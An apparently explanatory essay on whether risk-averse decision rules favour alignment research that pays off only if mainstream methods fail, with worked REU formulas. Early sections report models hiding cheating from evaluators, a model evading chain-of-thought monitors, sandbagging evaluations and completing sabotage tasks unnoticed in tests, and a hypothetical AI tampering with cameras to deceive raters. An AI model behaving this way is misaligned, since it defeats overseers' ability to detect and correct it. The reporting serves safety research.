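# Risk-averse decision rules and alignment research that pays off only if mainstream methods fail

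## Research that matters mainly if mainstream alignment methods fail

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from deceiving people or resisting correction. Most of it improves techniques that the leading developers already use. A smaller share prepares for the possibility that those techniques stop working as AI systems become more capable than people. These projects tend to have a low chance of success, and they will make little difference if today's techniques prove good enough. A funder must therefore decide how much to value a small chance of averting a disaster. The standard method is to multiply the chance by the size of the disaster. Some philosophers and economists defend other rules that give bad outcomes extra weight, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, and these rules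 seem at first sight to favour research for the worst case.

### Mainstream methods in 2026

The mainstream methods of alignment are training on human or AI feedback, monitoring and testing. A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgments with those of an AI system that applies a written list of principles. Developers also monitor their models, usually with another AI system that flags bad conduct, and test them before release.

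Mainstream alignment methods all depend on a person or system recognising bad behaviour. A model that cheats undetected earns the same reward as one that does the task honestly, and penalising the cheating that evaluators do catch can teach the model to hide it better. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, calls the current fixes "promising but partial" in his lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

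*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports encouraging results from a test of whether AI agents can do part of the repair work. The test covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on a small open model and saw its score. The score was based on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. It was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

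For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%, though the researchers could not revise them after seeing results. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of its gap within 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8 is at 72%.

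This makes mainstream methods look cheaper and more dependable against failures that can already be measured. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures with benchmarks and left aside harder problems such as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well, because human judges could miss an automated researcher's errors there. They also did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks.

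Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also controls its chain of thought better than Sol and less often writes incriminating information into it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning. Still, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour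 than the count alone suggests if the model has also become better at keeping incriminating information out of its chain of thought.

Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but it adds that this might not hold for future models.

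### Research for the case of failure

A moonshot is a research project with a low chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. In alignment, the payoff comes mainly in a hard world, meaning one where mainstream methods fail to align advanced AI.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano leads, works on a project of this sort. It expects modern machine-learning techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough, and it researches formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Developers could use an explanation of why a network behaves well in training to predict when it would stop behaving well, including in situations nobody has thought to test. Rob Wiblin, who introduces Christiano's lectures, calls the Center's work a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail.

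Christiano explained the reasoning behind such theoretical work earlier, in *My research methodology* (2021). Most alignment techniques depend on empirical facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He wanted a training method that would work however those facts turn out, so he aimed at the worst case. He alternates between proposing a training algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the algorithm if he finds even one such story.

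Christiano's opening example is close to RLHF. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan to covertly gather resources, tamper with the cameras and show a pleasing fiction, which would be rated higher than any real future could be. AI assistants might expose that plan to the raters. Christiano then describes another failure, in which the AI's knowledge of what happens off camera is too intricate for any assistant to break into parts and report. The process ends when nobody can find another failure story, or when the stories add up to an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to work at 25–50%.

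Other researchers start from the assumption that alignment has already failed. The talk *Plan B: Training LLMs to fail less severely* is about which goals and properties would still be good for a misaligned AI to have. One aim, which the speaker connects with the research group CLR, is to keep such a system free of spiteful or sadistic goals. Success would make the failure less bad without changing the probability of alignment, so this agenda has a different kind of payoff from the Alignment Research Center's.

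### What a moonshot is worth in expectation

Decision theory describes a choice with a few basic notions. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser cannot control, such as whether mainstream methods suffice. An outcome is what results when the chooser performs a certain act in a certain state. Every state has a probability, and every outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

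EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Someone who ranks acts by this sum is risk-neutral in utility, so she values a certain gain of 0.002 exactly as much as a 1-in-500 chance of a gain of 1.

A simple model needs only two probabilities. Let m be the probability that mainstream methods suffice, and let q be the probability that the moonshot works in a hard world. Suppose further that there are two outcomes, a good one with utility G and a bad one with utility B. Without the moonshot, the good outcome has probability m. With it, the total probability of a good outcome is

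s = m + (1 − m)q

and the gain in expected utility is

(s − m)(G − B) = (1 − m)q(G − B).

Take m = 0.8 and q = 0.01, and set G at 1 and B at 0. The states then look like this:

| State | Probability | Outcome without the moonshot | Outcome with the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream methods suffice | 0.8 | good | good |
| Hard world, moonshot works | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | bad | good |
| Hard world, moonshot fails | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | bad | bad |

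The moonshot raises expected utility from 0.8 to 0.802. If the bad outcome were the death of about eight billion people, and one counted only those lives, this gain of 0.002 would equal 16 million lives saved in expectation.

Nobody can measure m. Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class gives the probability of an AI takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. The same is true of m, and opinions differ widely. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) reports its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade, which implies a very low m. Christiano puts the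 risk of takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His figure does not translate directly into m, since a takeover could also happen if developers carelessly applied mainstream methods that would otherwise have sufficed.

The disagreement matters because the gain is proportional to 1 − m. With q fixed at 0.01, the gain is 0.005 at m = 0.5 and 0.0002 at m = 0.98. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about every technical detail of a project can therefore still differ by a factor of 25 about its value.

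The other factor, q, also depends on whether a method that looks right on paper works in practice, arrives in time and is adopted by the developers who build the dangerous systems. Suppose a research programme has a 0.25 chance of finding a promising strategy, the low end of Christiano's estimate in 2021. If, purely for illustration, the strategy then has a 0.2 chance of working in practice and a further 0.2 chance of coming into use in time, the combined probability is 0.01. Estimates of a programme's scientific promise can therefore be far higher than its q. A funder should also subtract whatever chance the programme would have had without her money.

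### Reasons that need no risk aversion

A risk-neutral funder may still prefer to fund research for worlds where alignment is hard, because an extra unit of effort may achieve the most there.

One of these reasons is neglect. Early money in a line of research usually achieves more than later money. If the first ten million dollars raise q from 0 to 0.01 and the next ten million raise it only to 0.015, then with m at 0.8 the first grant is worth 0.002 and the next one 0.001. Where many researchers work on mainstream methods and few on alternatives, a funder may achieve more by supporting the alternatives, even though hard worlds are improbable. Automation could widen the difference. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. If AI agents take over the work that benchmarks can score,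 human attention will be scarcest for work without benchmarks, which includes much of the research for hard worlds. This is an inference from their figures, and it weakens if theorists also learn to automate their own work.

Neglect matters more if the mainstream methods tend to fail together. Three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.2 all fail at once with probability 0.008 if their failures are independent, and with probability 0.2 if a single cause defeats them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to see how much they overlap, and notes that techniques with identical failure modes would give no additional protection. If one cause has defeated all three safeguards, a method that rests on different principles can still add to s, and q measures that possibility.

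Research effort also makes more difference when the outcome is still undecided. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts scenarios by how hard AI safety turns out to be. In optimistic scenarios, techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, and the right course is not to build one. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. It says mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its internals, appears to be the most promising approach in the harder of these.

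In the model's terms, this supports work on hard worlds only up to a point. Hard worlds include the difficult part of the intermediate range, where a moonshot might work, and the whole pessimistic range, where it cannot. If a moonshot cannot work in half of all hard worlds, it must have a success rate of 0.02 in the other half for q to be 0.01. An argument that alignment is harder than people think lowers m, which raises the value of a moonshot, but it may lower q by as much or more.

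A backup plan may come too late if nobody begins it until mainstream methods have visibly failed. A theory takes years to develop, and Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. One advantage of Christiano's worst-case procedure is that researchers can pursue it with pen and paper before they know what advanced AI will look like.

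Even a moonshot that fails can produce useful results. Christiano thought that an unsuccessful search would probably find simple situations in which misalignment looks inevitable. Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario, the task of safety research is to provide convincing evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, so that institutions can act to stop dangerous systems from being built. The formula (1 − m)q(G − B) leaves out the value of such results, which could be large for a theoretical project with clear negative results.

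Philip Trammell argues in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how good the future would be given that somebody had to prevent it. In his example, protection against asteroids saves worlds regardless of their inhabitants' character, whereas protection against nuclear war disproportionately saves worlds whose people are prone to violence, and those worlds may have worse futures. The model therefore needs a separate utility for the good outcome in a rescued hard world, instead of G. If that utility is only halfway between B and G, the gain from the moonshot falls from 0.002 to 0.001.

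Trammell did not argue for or against focusing on worlds where alignment is hard. His correction is probably modest there, since the difficulty depends mostly on how machine learning works, which is weak evidence about how people would use the future. The correction is larger if alignment is hard partly because developers are reckless, or if alignment only partly succeeds. One reader of the essay expected this reasoning to count against approaches that risk producing an "almost aligned" AI. Another gave alignment research as an example of work that has the most impact when the problem is neither too hard nor too easy, which is close to Anthropic's position.

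One objection to the whole case for hard worlds is that effort should go where success is most likely. A mainstream project that raised m from 0.8 to 0.803 would be worth 0.003, 50% more than the moonshot, and its backers could see it working. Anthropic gives a reason to expect such gains. It believes that rapid scientific progress requires constant contact with the object of study, and that researchers who lack this contact easily fix on problems that never arise. Christiano conceded part of this in *My research methodology*, where he guessed that there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

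The advice is wrong if it considers only a project's chance of success and not what success would change. A project that is almost certain to improve a safeguard adds nothing to s if the safeguard would have held anyway. A risk-neutral funder should compare projects by how much they raise s, but moonshots are not guaranteed to raise it more. If q is low and m is responsive, mainstream work raises s much more.

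### Insurance or gamble

Does risk aversion add a further reason to fund moonshots?

The intuitive answer is yes, because a moonshot resembles insurance. A homeowner buys fire insurance even though the premium exceeds the expected payout, because the money arrives when she needs it most. Similarly, a moonshot helps only in hard worlds, where the alternative is the worst outcome in the model. On this view, someone who especially dreads that outcome should be willing to give up more for the project than its expected gain of 0.002 would justify.

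Intuitively, risk aversion seems to count against such a project because it is a gamble, and cautious people usually avoid long shots. If mainstream methods have a 0.8 chance of succeeding (m) and the project has a 0.01 chance of succeeding if they fail (q), the project changes the outcome in one case out of 500. The comparison with insurance is also weak, because a fire policy pays out whenever the house burns down, whereas the project succeeds in only one of every hundred cases where mainstream methods fail.

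Some of this conflict comes from an ambiguity in "risk aversion", which the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explained in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*. A person can be risk-averse about the difference she herself makes, so that she wants to be certain her contribution changes how well the world goes. Work against extinction is then a very bad choice for her, because the chance that her own effort decides the outcome is, as Greaves put it, "minuscule". But people normally mean aversion to risk in something like the total value in the universe. Someone risk-averse in that sense puts more emphasis on avoiding very bad outcomes than a risk-neutral person does, and Greaves expected her to favour work against extinction more.

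Greaves was speaking of extinction risk in general, and she offered no formula. Her distinction explains much of the appeal of the gamble intuition, since the 499 wasted cases are those in which the funder makes no difference. It also leaves a problem for the insurance intuition, because even a funder who cares only about how the world turns out gets very little safety from this moonshot, which lowers the probability of the bad outcome from 0.2 to 0.198. Whether a risk-averse rule values that reduction at more or less than 0.002 depends on how the rule distributes its extra weight.

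## Risk-weighted expected utility and other ways to be risk-averse

Under Lara Buchak's rule, an outcome gets extra weight according to its rank, that is, according to how low it stands among the possible outcomes of the same option. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, derives the rule from ordinary expected utility with the example of a trip to the beach. The trip has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is

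0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

### From expected utility to REU

One can reach the same total by adding up levels of utility instead of outcomes. The beachgoer is certain to get at least 2. With probability 0.8 (warm or hot weather) she gets at least 1 more, and with probability 0.4 (hot weather) she gets a further 3:

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

So far this is only a rearrangement. It helps because it separates the guaranteed minimum from the possible improvements on it, and Buchak argues that rationality does not dictate how much those improvements must count. Someone who cares most about how things go if they go badly may give the extra 1 a weight below 0.8 and the extra 3 a weight below 0.4. The risk function r converts each probability of getting at least so much into such a weight. If r(x) = x², then 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the trip is worth

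2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

With this risk function, the trip's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is 3.12. A person with this risk function would therefore give up the trip for anything certain to be worth more than 3.12, while an expected-utility maximiser would require more than 4.

For the general formula, list the outcomes from worst to best, so that u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting outcome i or one higher on the list. Then

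REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

With only two outcomes, a bad one with utility B and a good one with utility G and probability p, REU is B + r(p)(G − B). If r(x) = x, REU equals expected utility.

The function r takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never decrease. These conditions keep the REU of an option between its worst and its best utility, so an option with the same utility in every state has exactly that utility as its REU. Buchak mentions two optional conditions, that r is continuous and that it always increases. Easwaran (2026) includes both in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* and explains that if r always increases, making any possible outcome better raises the REU of the option. The rule then respects stochastic dominance: it ranks one option above another whenever the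 first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Easwaran connects this with Buchak's view of decision theory as reasoning about means and ends: a chance of something better always counts in an option's favour, but not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

A convex r, one that gets steeper from left to right, makes a person risk-averse. The usual example is r(x) = xᵏ with k above 1. With k below 1, the function is concave and the person is risk-inclined. Buchak counts someone as risk-averse if they dislike a wider spread around the same average. For example, a gamble that gives a utility of 3 or 5 with probability 0.1 each, and 4 otherwise, has the same average as a certain utility of 4. With k = 2, the gamble has an REU of 3 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 3.82, which is less than the certain option's 4.

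The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a more familiar example in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). A birdwatcher called Sheila gets one unit of utility from each new species she sees, however many she has already seen. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, which she thinks are equally likely. Leighton Moss has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49. Its REU is 100 × r(0.5), so she should choose Shapwick Heath if r(0.5) is below 0.49. For a power function, that means any k above about 1.03, which is very slight risk aversion. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew regards as moderate, Leighton Moss is worth about 35 certain species, and at k = 2 it is worth 25.

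### Where the rule comes from

The economist John Quiggin introduced the mathematics of this approach in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). To avoid an old difficulty in turning probabilities into weights, he applied r to the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. Applying r separately to the probability of each outcome can make a gamble worth less than its worst outcome. For the beach trip with r(x) = x², it gives 0.04 × 2 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.16 × 6 = 1.52, although the trip has a utility of at least 2 in any weather. A person who valued the trip this way would prefer a certain 1.6 to it. Peter Wakker defends Quiggin's method as the sound way to transform probabilities in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) settled some remaining questions about Quiggin's mathematics with a minor change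 to his axioms.

Easwaran points out that Buchak's formula is the same as Quiggin's. Quiggin was describing how people choose, whereas Buchak holds that it can be rational to choose this way. She also extends the theory to subjective probabilities, which express how confident the chooser is. Any figures for m and q are probabilities of this kind.

### Rank, not badness

Pettigrew writes the rule as a weighted sum of whole outcomes, which makes it easier to see which outcomes get extra weight. The weight of an outcome is r applied to the probability of getting at least that much utility, minus r applied to the probability of getting more. For the beach trip with k = 2, the weights are as follows.

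| Weather | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 |
| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum is again 3.12. The weight on cold weather is nearly twice its probability, but only because cold is the worst case for the beach. Suppose the same person could walk in a forest instead, with utility 5 if it is cold, 3 if it is warm and 4 if it is hot. Warm weather has the same probability and utility as before, but it is now the worst case, so its weight is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Cold weather is now the best case, and its weight is 0.04. The walk has an REU of 3.40, so she should prefer it to the beach, even though its expected utility is lower, at 3.8.

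Likewise, REU gives extra weight to bad outcomes, not to hard worlds as such. A hard world in which the moonshot works has a good outcome, so it ranks with the worlds in which mainstream methods sufficed. In the two-outcome model, REU therefore depends only on the total probability of the good outcome, regardless of the state in which it occurs. REU is B + r(s)(G − B) with the moonshot and B + r(m)(G − B) without it.

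### Diminishing marginal utility and the Allais choices

Economists have traditionally attributed risk aversion to diminishing marginal utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, an expected-utility maximiser will prefer $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two coffee drinkers to show that people can also be risk-averse for another reason. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a cup. The other enjoys each of several cups equally but wants a very large upside before she will give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. Expected-utility theory has to give both a utility function that flattens out, which misdescribes how the second drinker feels about coffee. REU represents the two reasons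 separately, with the utility function showing how much she values a second cup and the risk function r showing her attitude to risk.

In the two-outcome model, diminishing marginal utility cannot make a funder risk-averse. Her expected utility is B + s(G − B), which rises linearly with s for any values of G and B. The shape of her utility function matters only when she compares the moonshot with an option whose stakes differ in size, such as saving a few lives today. A risk function, however, can make a 0.002 gain in probability worth more at one value of m than at another.

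The best-known evidence that people have such an attitude comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described four gambles in 1953. A draw from a hundred numbered tickets makes them easy to compare:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

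Most people prefer L1 to L2, because 10% and 11% are nearly the same chance and $5 million is far more than $1 million. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 is certain. No utility function allows both preferences. Suppose the utility of $0 is 0, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring L1 to L2 then means that 0.1 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1). Preferring L4 to L3 means that u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.1 × u(5), and hence that 0.11 × u(1) > 0.1 × u(5). These inequalities contradict each other because, as the table shows, L1 and L2 differ from each other exactly as L3 and L4 do, and only the shared prize on tickets 12 to 100 changes between the pairs.

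A convex r allows both preferences. If u(1) is 1, u(5) is 2 and k is 2, then L1 is worth 0.02 and L2 0.0121, while L4 is worth 1 and L3 0.9901. These preferences do not require diminishing marginal utility. If $5 million has five times the utility of $1 million, a k of 2.3 still produces them.

Ticket 1 explains the reversal. Raising its prize from $0 to $1 million increases the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point, whatever the other tickets pay. In L1 the chance rises from 10% to 11%, and with k = 2 this improvement has a weight of 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. In L3 it rises from 99% to 100%, and the weight is 1² − 0.99² = 0.0199, more than nine times as much. An expected-utility maximiser gives both improvements a weight of 0.01.

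Defenders of expected utility can reply that the outcomes are described incompletely. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L3 gets nothing and also regrets having passed up a certain million, and if "nothing, with regret" is worse than plain nothing, the contradiction disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if one can always redescribe the outcomes, expected-utility theory may rule out almost nothing. The reply also seems less convincing for an altruistic funder, because she is comparing ways the whole world could go, and her own regret is a tiny part of them.

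A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin raises a second difficulty for the traditional explanation. Suppose that someone is modestly cautious about small bets and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which is absurdly cautious. REU does not have this consequence if she considers each bet by itself. With utility proportional to money and r(0.5) = 0.47, she rejects the small bet but accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds about $1,130.

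Risk aversion concerns how to weigh outcomes whose probabilities are known, whereas ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to rely on options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities.

### Maximin

Someone who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The beach trip is then worth 2 and Leighton Moss is worth nothing, however unlikely the bad weather or the early migration is. This is the REU formula with r(x) = 0 for every x below 1 and r(1) = 1. That function is flat until it jumps at 1, so it fails the conditions that r be continuous and strictly increasing. Maximin also violates stochastic dominance, because it treats two options with the same worst outcome as equally good even if one of them is far more likely to turn out well.

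Maximin therefore cannot support the moonshot. The bad outcome is still possible with the moonshot, so the worst case is unchanged and the project has no value under maximin. Buchak describes a similar choice between a programme that makes nuclear war less likely and one that slightly improves everyone's health whatever happens. Maximin ranks the health programme higher because it improves the worst case, in which nuclear war happens.

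The power functions approach maximin as k grows, because xᵏ shrinks towards 0 for any x below 1. A funder with an extremely high k would therefore be almost indifferent to the moonshot too. This may be surprising, since one would expect people who most dread the worst outcome to care most about making it less likely.

Easwaran discusses another rule, leximin, that fits this expectation better. Its followers also start with the worst outcome, but if two options share it, they prefer the one that makes it less probable. They would rank the moonshot above every project that leaves the probability of the bad outcome unchanged, however much good those projects might do. Maximin and leximin therefore place the moonshot's value at opposite extremes, even though both start from the worst case.

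Easwaran's own proposal is less extreme than leximin. He keeps r increasing everywhere but lets it rise to infinity as the probability approaches 1. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so any improvement in it outweighs everything else. When two options have the same worst outcome, the choice depends on the rest of the function. One of his examples is r(x) = −log(1 − x), which makes an option worth −log(1 − s) in the two-outcome model with B at 0 and G at 1. Since 1 − s equals (1 − m)(1 − q), the moonshot adds −log(1 − q), which is about 0.01 when q is 0.01 and doesn't depend on m. Funders who used this function could therefore disagree sharply about whether mainstream methods will suffice and still put the same value on the moonshot. Few people would accept infinite weight on the worst outcome, but the example shows that the moonshot's value depends heavily on the shape of r close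 to certainty.

### Weights that depend on how bad an outcome is

Multiplying every utility by a million changes no choice under REU. A person has one risk function, and it applies equally to a wager over coffee and to a decision about human survival. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, count this as a defect, because people may reasonably treat risk differently when gambling for loose change than when gambling for millions of dollars. They propose weighted-linear utility (WLU) as a better account of rational choice. Fishburn (1988) had covered the theory earlier, in a section of *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*.

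In WLU, each outcome has a weight w(u) that depends on how good or bad it is. One multiplies the probability of every outcome by its weight and then takes the average:

WLU = [p₁w(u₁)u₁ + … + pₙw(uₙ)uₙ] / [p₁w(u₁) + … + pₙw(uₙ)].

If every outcome has the same weight, this is expected utility. If worse outcomes have larger weights, the person is risk-averse. Suppose that w is 4 for a utility of 2, 2 for a utility of 3 and 1 for a utility of 6. The beach trip is then worth (1.6 + 2.4 + 2.4) / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 3.2, close to its REU of 3.12. On the forest walk, 3 is the lowest utility, but its w is still 2. Its share of the total weight can change, because that share also depends on the weights of the other outcomes.

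Under WLU, risk aversion can vary with the stakes. If a coin flip has a bad outcome with weight b and a good outcome with weight 1, its WLU lies 1/(1 + b) of the way from the bad outcome's utility to the good one's. When the bad outcome is a lost bet and b is 1.1, that fraction is 48%, close to the risk-neutral 50%. When the bad outcome is a catastrophe and b is 4, the fraction is 20%. Under REU with k = 2, it is 25% in both cases.

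Williamson and Bottomley also object that REU violates an axiom called Betweenness. They argue that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting chance pick one. Suppose Sheila has k = 2 and is therefore indifferent between seeing 25 species for certain and going to Leighton Moss. If a fair coin decides which she gets, she will see no new species with probability 0.25, 25 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.25. The REU of the coin toss is 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75, so she would give up six species to avoid a toss between two options she values equally.

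Under WLU this cannot happen. The WLU of an option is the number V at which the weighted gains and losses relative to V cancel out. If they cancel at the same V for two options, they also cancel at V for any lottery between those options. A defender of REU can answer that the coin toss changes the chance of ending up with very little, which is what a risk-averse person cares about. Whether this is a good answer depends on how plausible one finds Betweenness in itself.

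Under WLU, if w falls too steeply, improving a good outcome can lower an option's value, because the improved outcome then gets very little weight in the average. The theory therefore needs a limit on how fast w may fall. WLU is also hard to apply to alignment research, because a funder needs to know w for human extinction and cannot infer it from any choice she has made at smaller stakes. Under REU, the k that describes her ordinary choices also applies to catastrophes. This makes REU much easier to use, but it will mislead her if her attitude to risk depends on the stakes.

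### Reading k off a choice

A single answer is enough to estimate k if r is a power function. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report on charitable giving, describes levels of risk aversion by means of a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble once its chance of success exceeds 1%. Suppose that someone needs a chance of at least 5%. At that point the two options are worth the same to her, so if every life counts equally,

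1,000 × r(0.05) = 10, and therefore r(0.05) = 0.01.

With r(x) = xᵏ this gives k = log 0.01 / log 0.05, or about 1.54. Other answers give other values:

| Options she finds equally good | Point on r | k |
|---|---|---|
| 49 species for certain, or 100 with probability 0.5 | r(0.5) = 0.49 | 1.03 |
| 35 species for certain, or 100 with probability 0.5 | r(0.5) = 0.35 | 1.51 |
| 10 lives for certain, or 1,000 with probability 0.03 | r(0.03) = 0.01 | 1.31 |
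| 10 lives for certain, or 1,000 with probability 0.05 | r(0.05) = 0.01 | 1.54 |
| 10 lives for certain, or 1,000 with probability 0.1 | r(0.1) = 0.01 | 2 |

Rethink Priorities asks this question about the difference a donor makes, so the worst outcome is saving nobody. The same calculation works for risk aversion about how the world turns out, provided nothing else in the world is uncertain. If other people's lives are also at risk in the background, the ranking of outcomes changes and the answer no longer gives r(0.05) directly.

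A power function is also only one of many risk functions that fit a given answer. Another convex function with r(0.05) = 0.01 consists of two straight lines, a shallow one up to that point and a steeper one from there to r(1) = 1. According to Buchak, many people have an S-shaped risk function, which makes them risk-inclined about small chances. Their answer to a question about a 5% chance could suggest a k below 1 even if they are cautious about larger chances.

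A funder who puts m at 0.8 needs to know the shape of r around 0.8, and she can learn little about that from a question about a 5% chance. With k = 1.54, she values a 0.8 chance of saving 1,000 people as much as saving about 710 for certain. With the function made of two straight lines, she values it as much as saving 792 for certain, even though both functions fit her answer about the 5% chance exactly. She would learn more by asking herself about several chances close to 0.8.

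## What a small chance of averting disaster is worth to a risk-averse agent

Whether risk aversion favours a moonshot depends mainly on how likely disaster already is. Under REU, a risk-averse funder should value a small reduction in risk at more than the expected utility it adds if she expects things to go well, and at less if she expects disaster. If she is nearly certain of disaster, she should value it at almost nothing. These results apply Buchak's formula to the two-outcome model and are not from her own work.

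### The risk multiplier

With the good outcome at utility 1 and disaster at 0, REU is r(m) without the moonshot and r(s) with it, and the gain in expected utility is s − m. Dividing the REU gain by the expected-utility gain gives the risk multiplier:

risk multiplier = [r(s) − r(m)] / (s − m)

The multiplier is the slope of the line between the points at m and s on a graph of r. A moonshot with a small q puts s only slightly above m, so the multiplier is close to r′(s), the slope of the curve at s. For r(x) = xᵏ, r′(s) is ksᵏ⁻¹.

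When k = 2, the multiplier is exactly s + m, because s² − m² = (s + m)(s − m). Its values for a moonshot with q = 0.01 are as follows.

| m | s | Gain in expected utility | Risk multiplier | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.802 | 0.0020 | 1.60 | 0.0032 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.0070 | 0.61 | 0.0042 |
| 0.05 | 0.0595 | 0.0095 | 0.11 | 0.0010 |

At m = 0.8, the moonshot saves 16 million lives in expectation, and the risk-averse funder values it as much as saving 26 million for certain. At m = 0.05, it saves 76 million in expectation, but she values it only as much as saving 8 million for certain.

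To see why, imagine a thousand equally likely futures ranked from best to worst. At m = 0.8, the first 800 are good and the last 200 are disasters. The moonshot turns two of the disasters into good futures, which take places 801 and 802. REU with k = 2 gives place 801 a weight of 0.801² − 0.8², or about 0.0016, while expected utility gives it 0.001. At m = 0.05, only 50 futures are good, and the moonshot adds nine or ten more, starting at place 51. REU gives place 51 a weight of 0.051² − 0.05², or about 0.0001.

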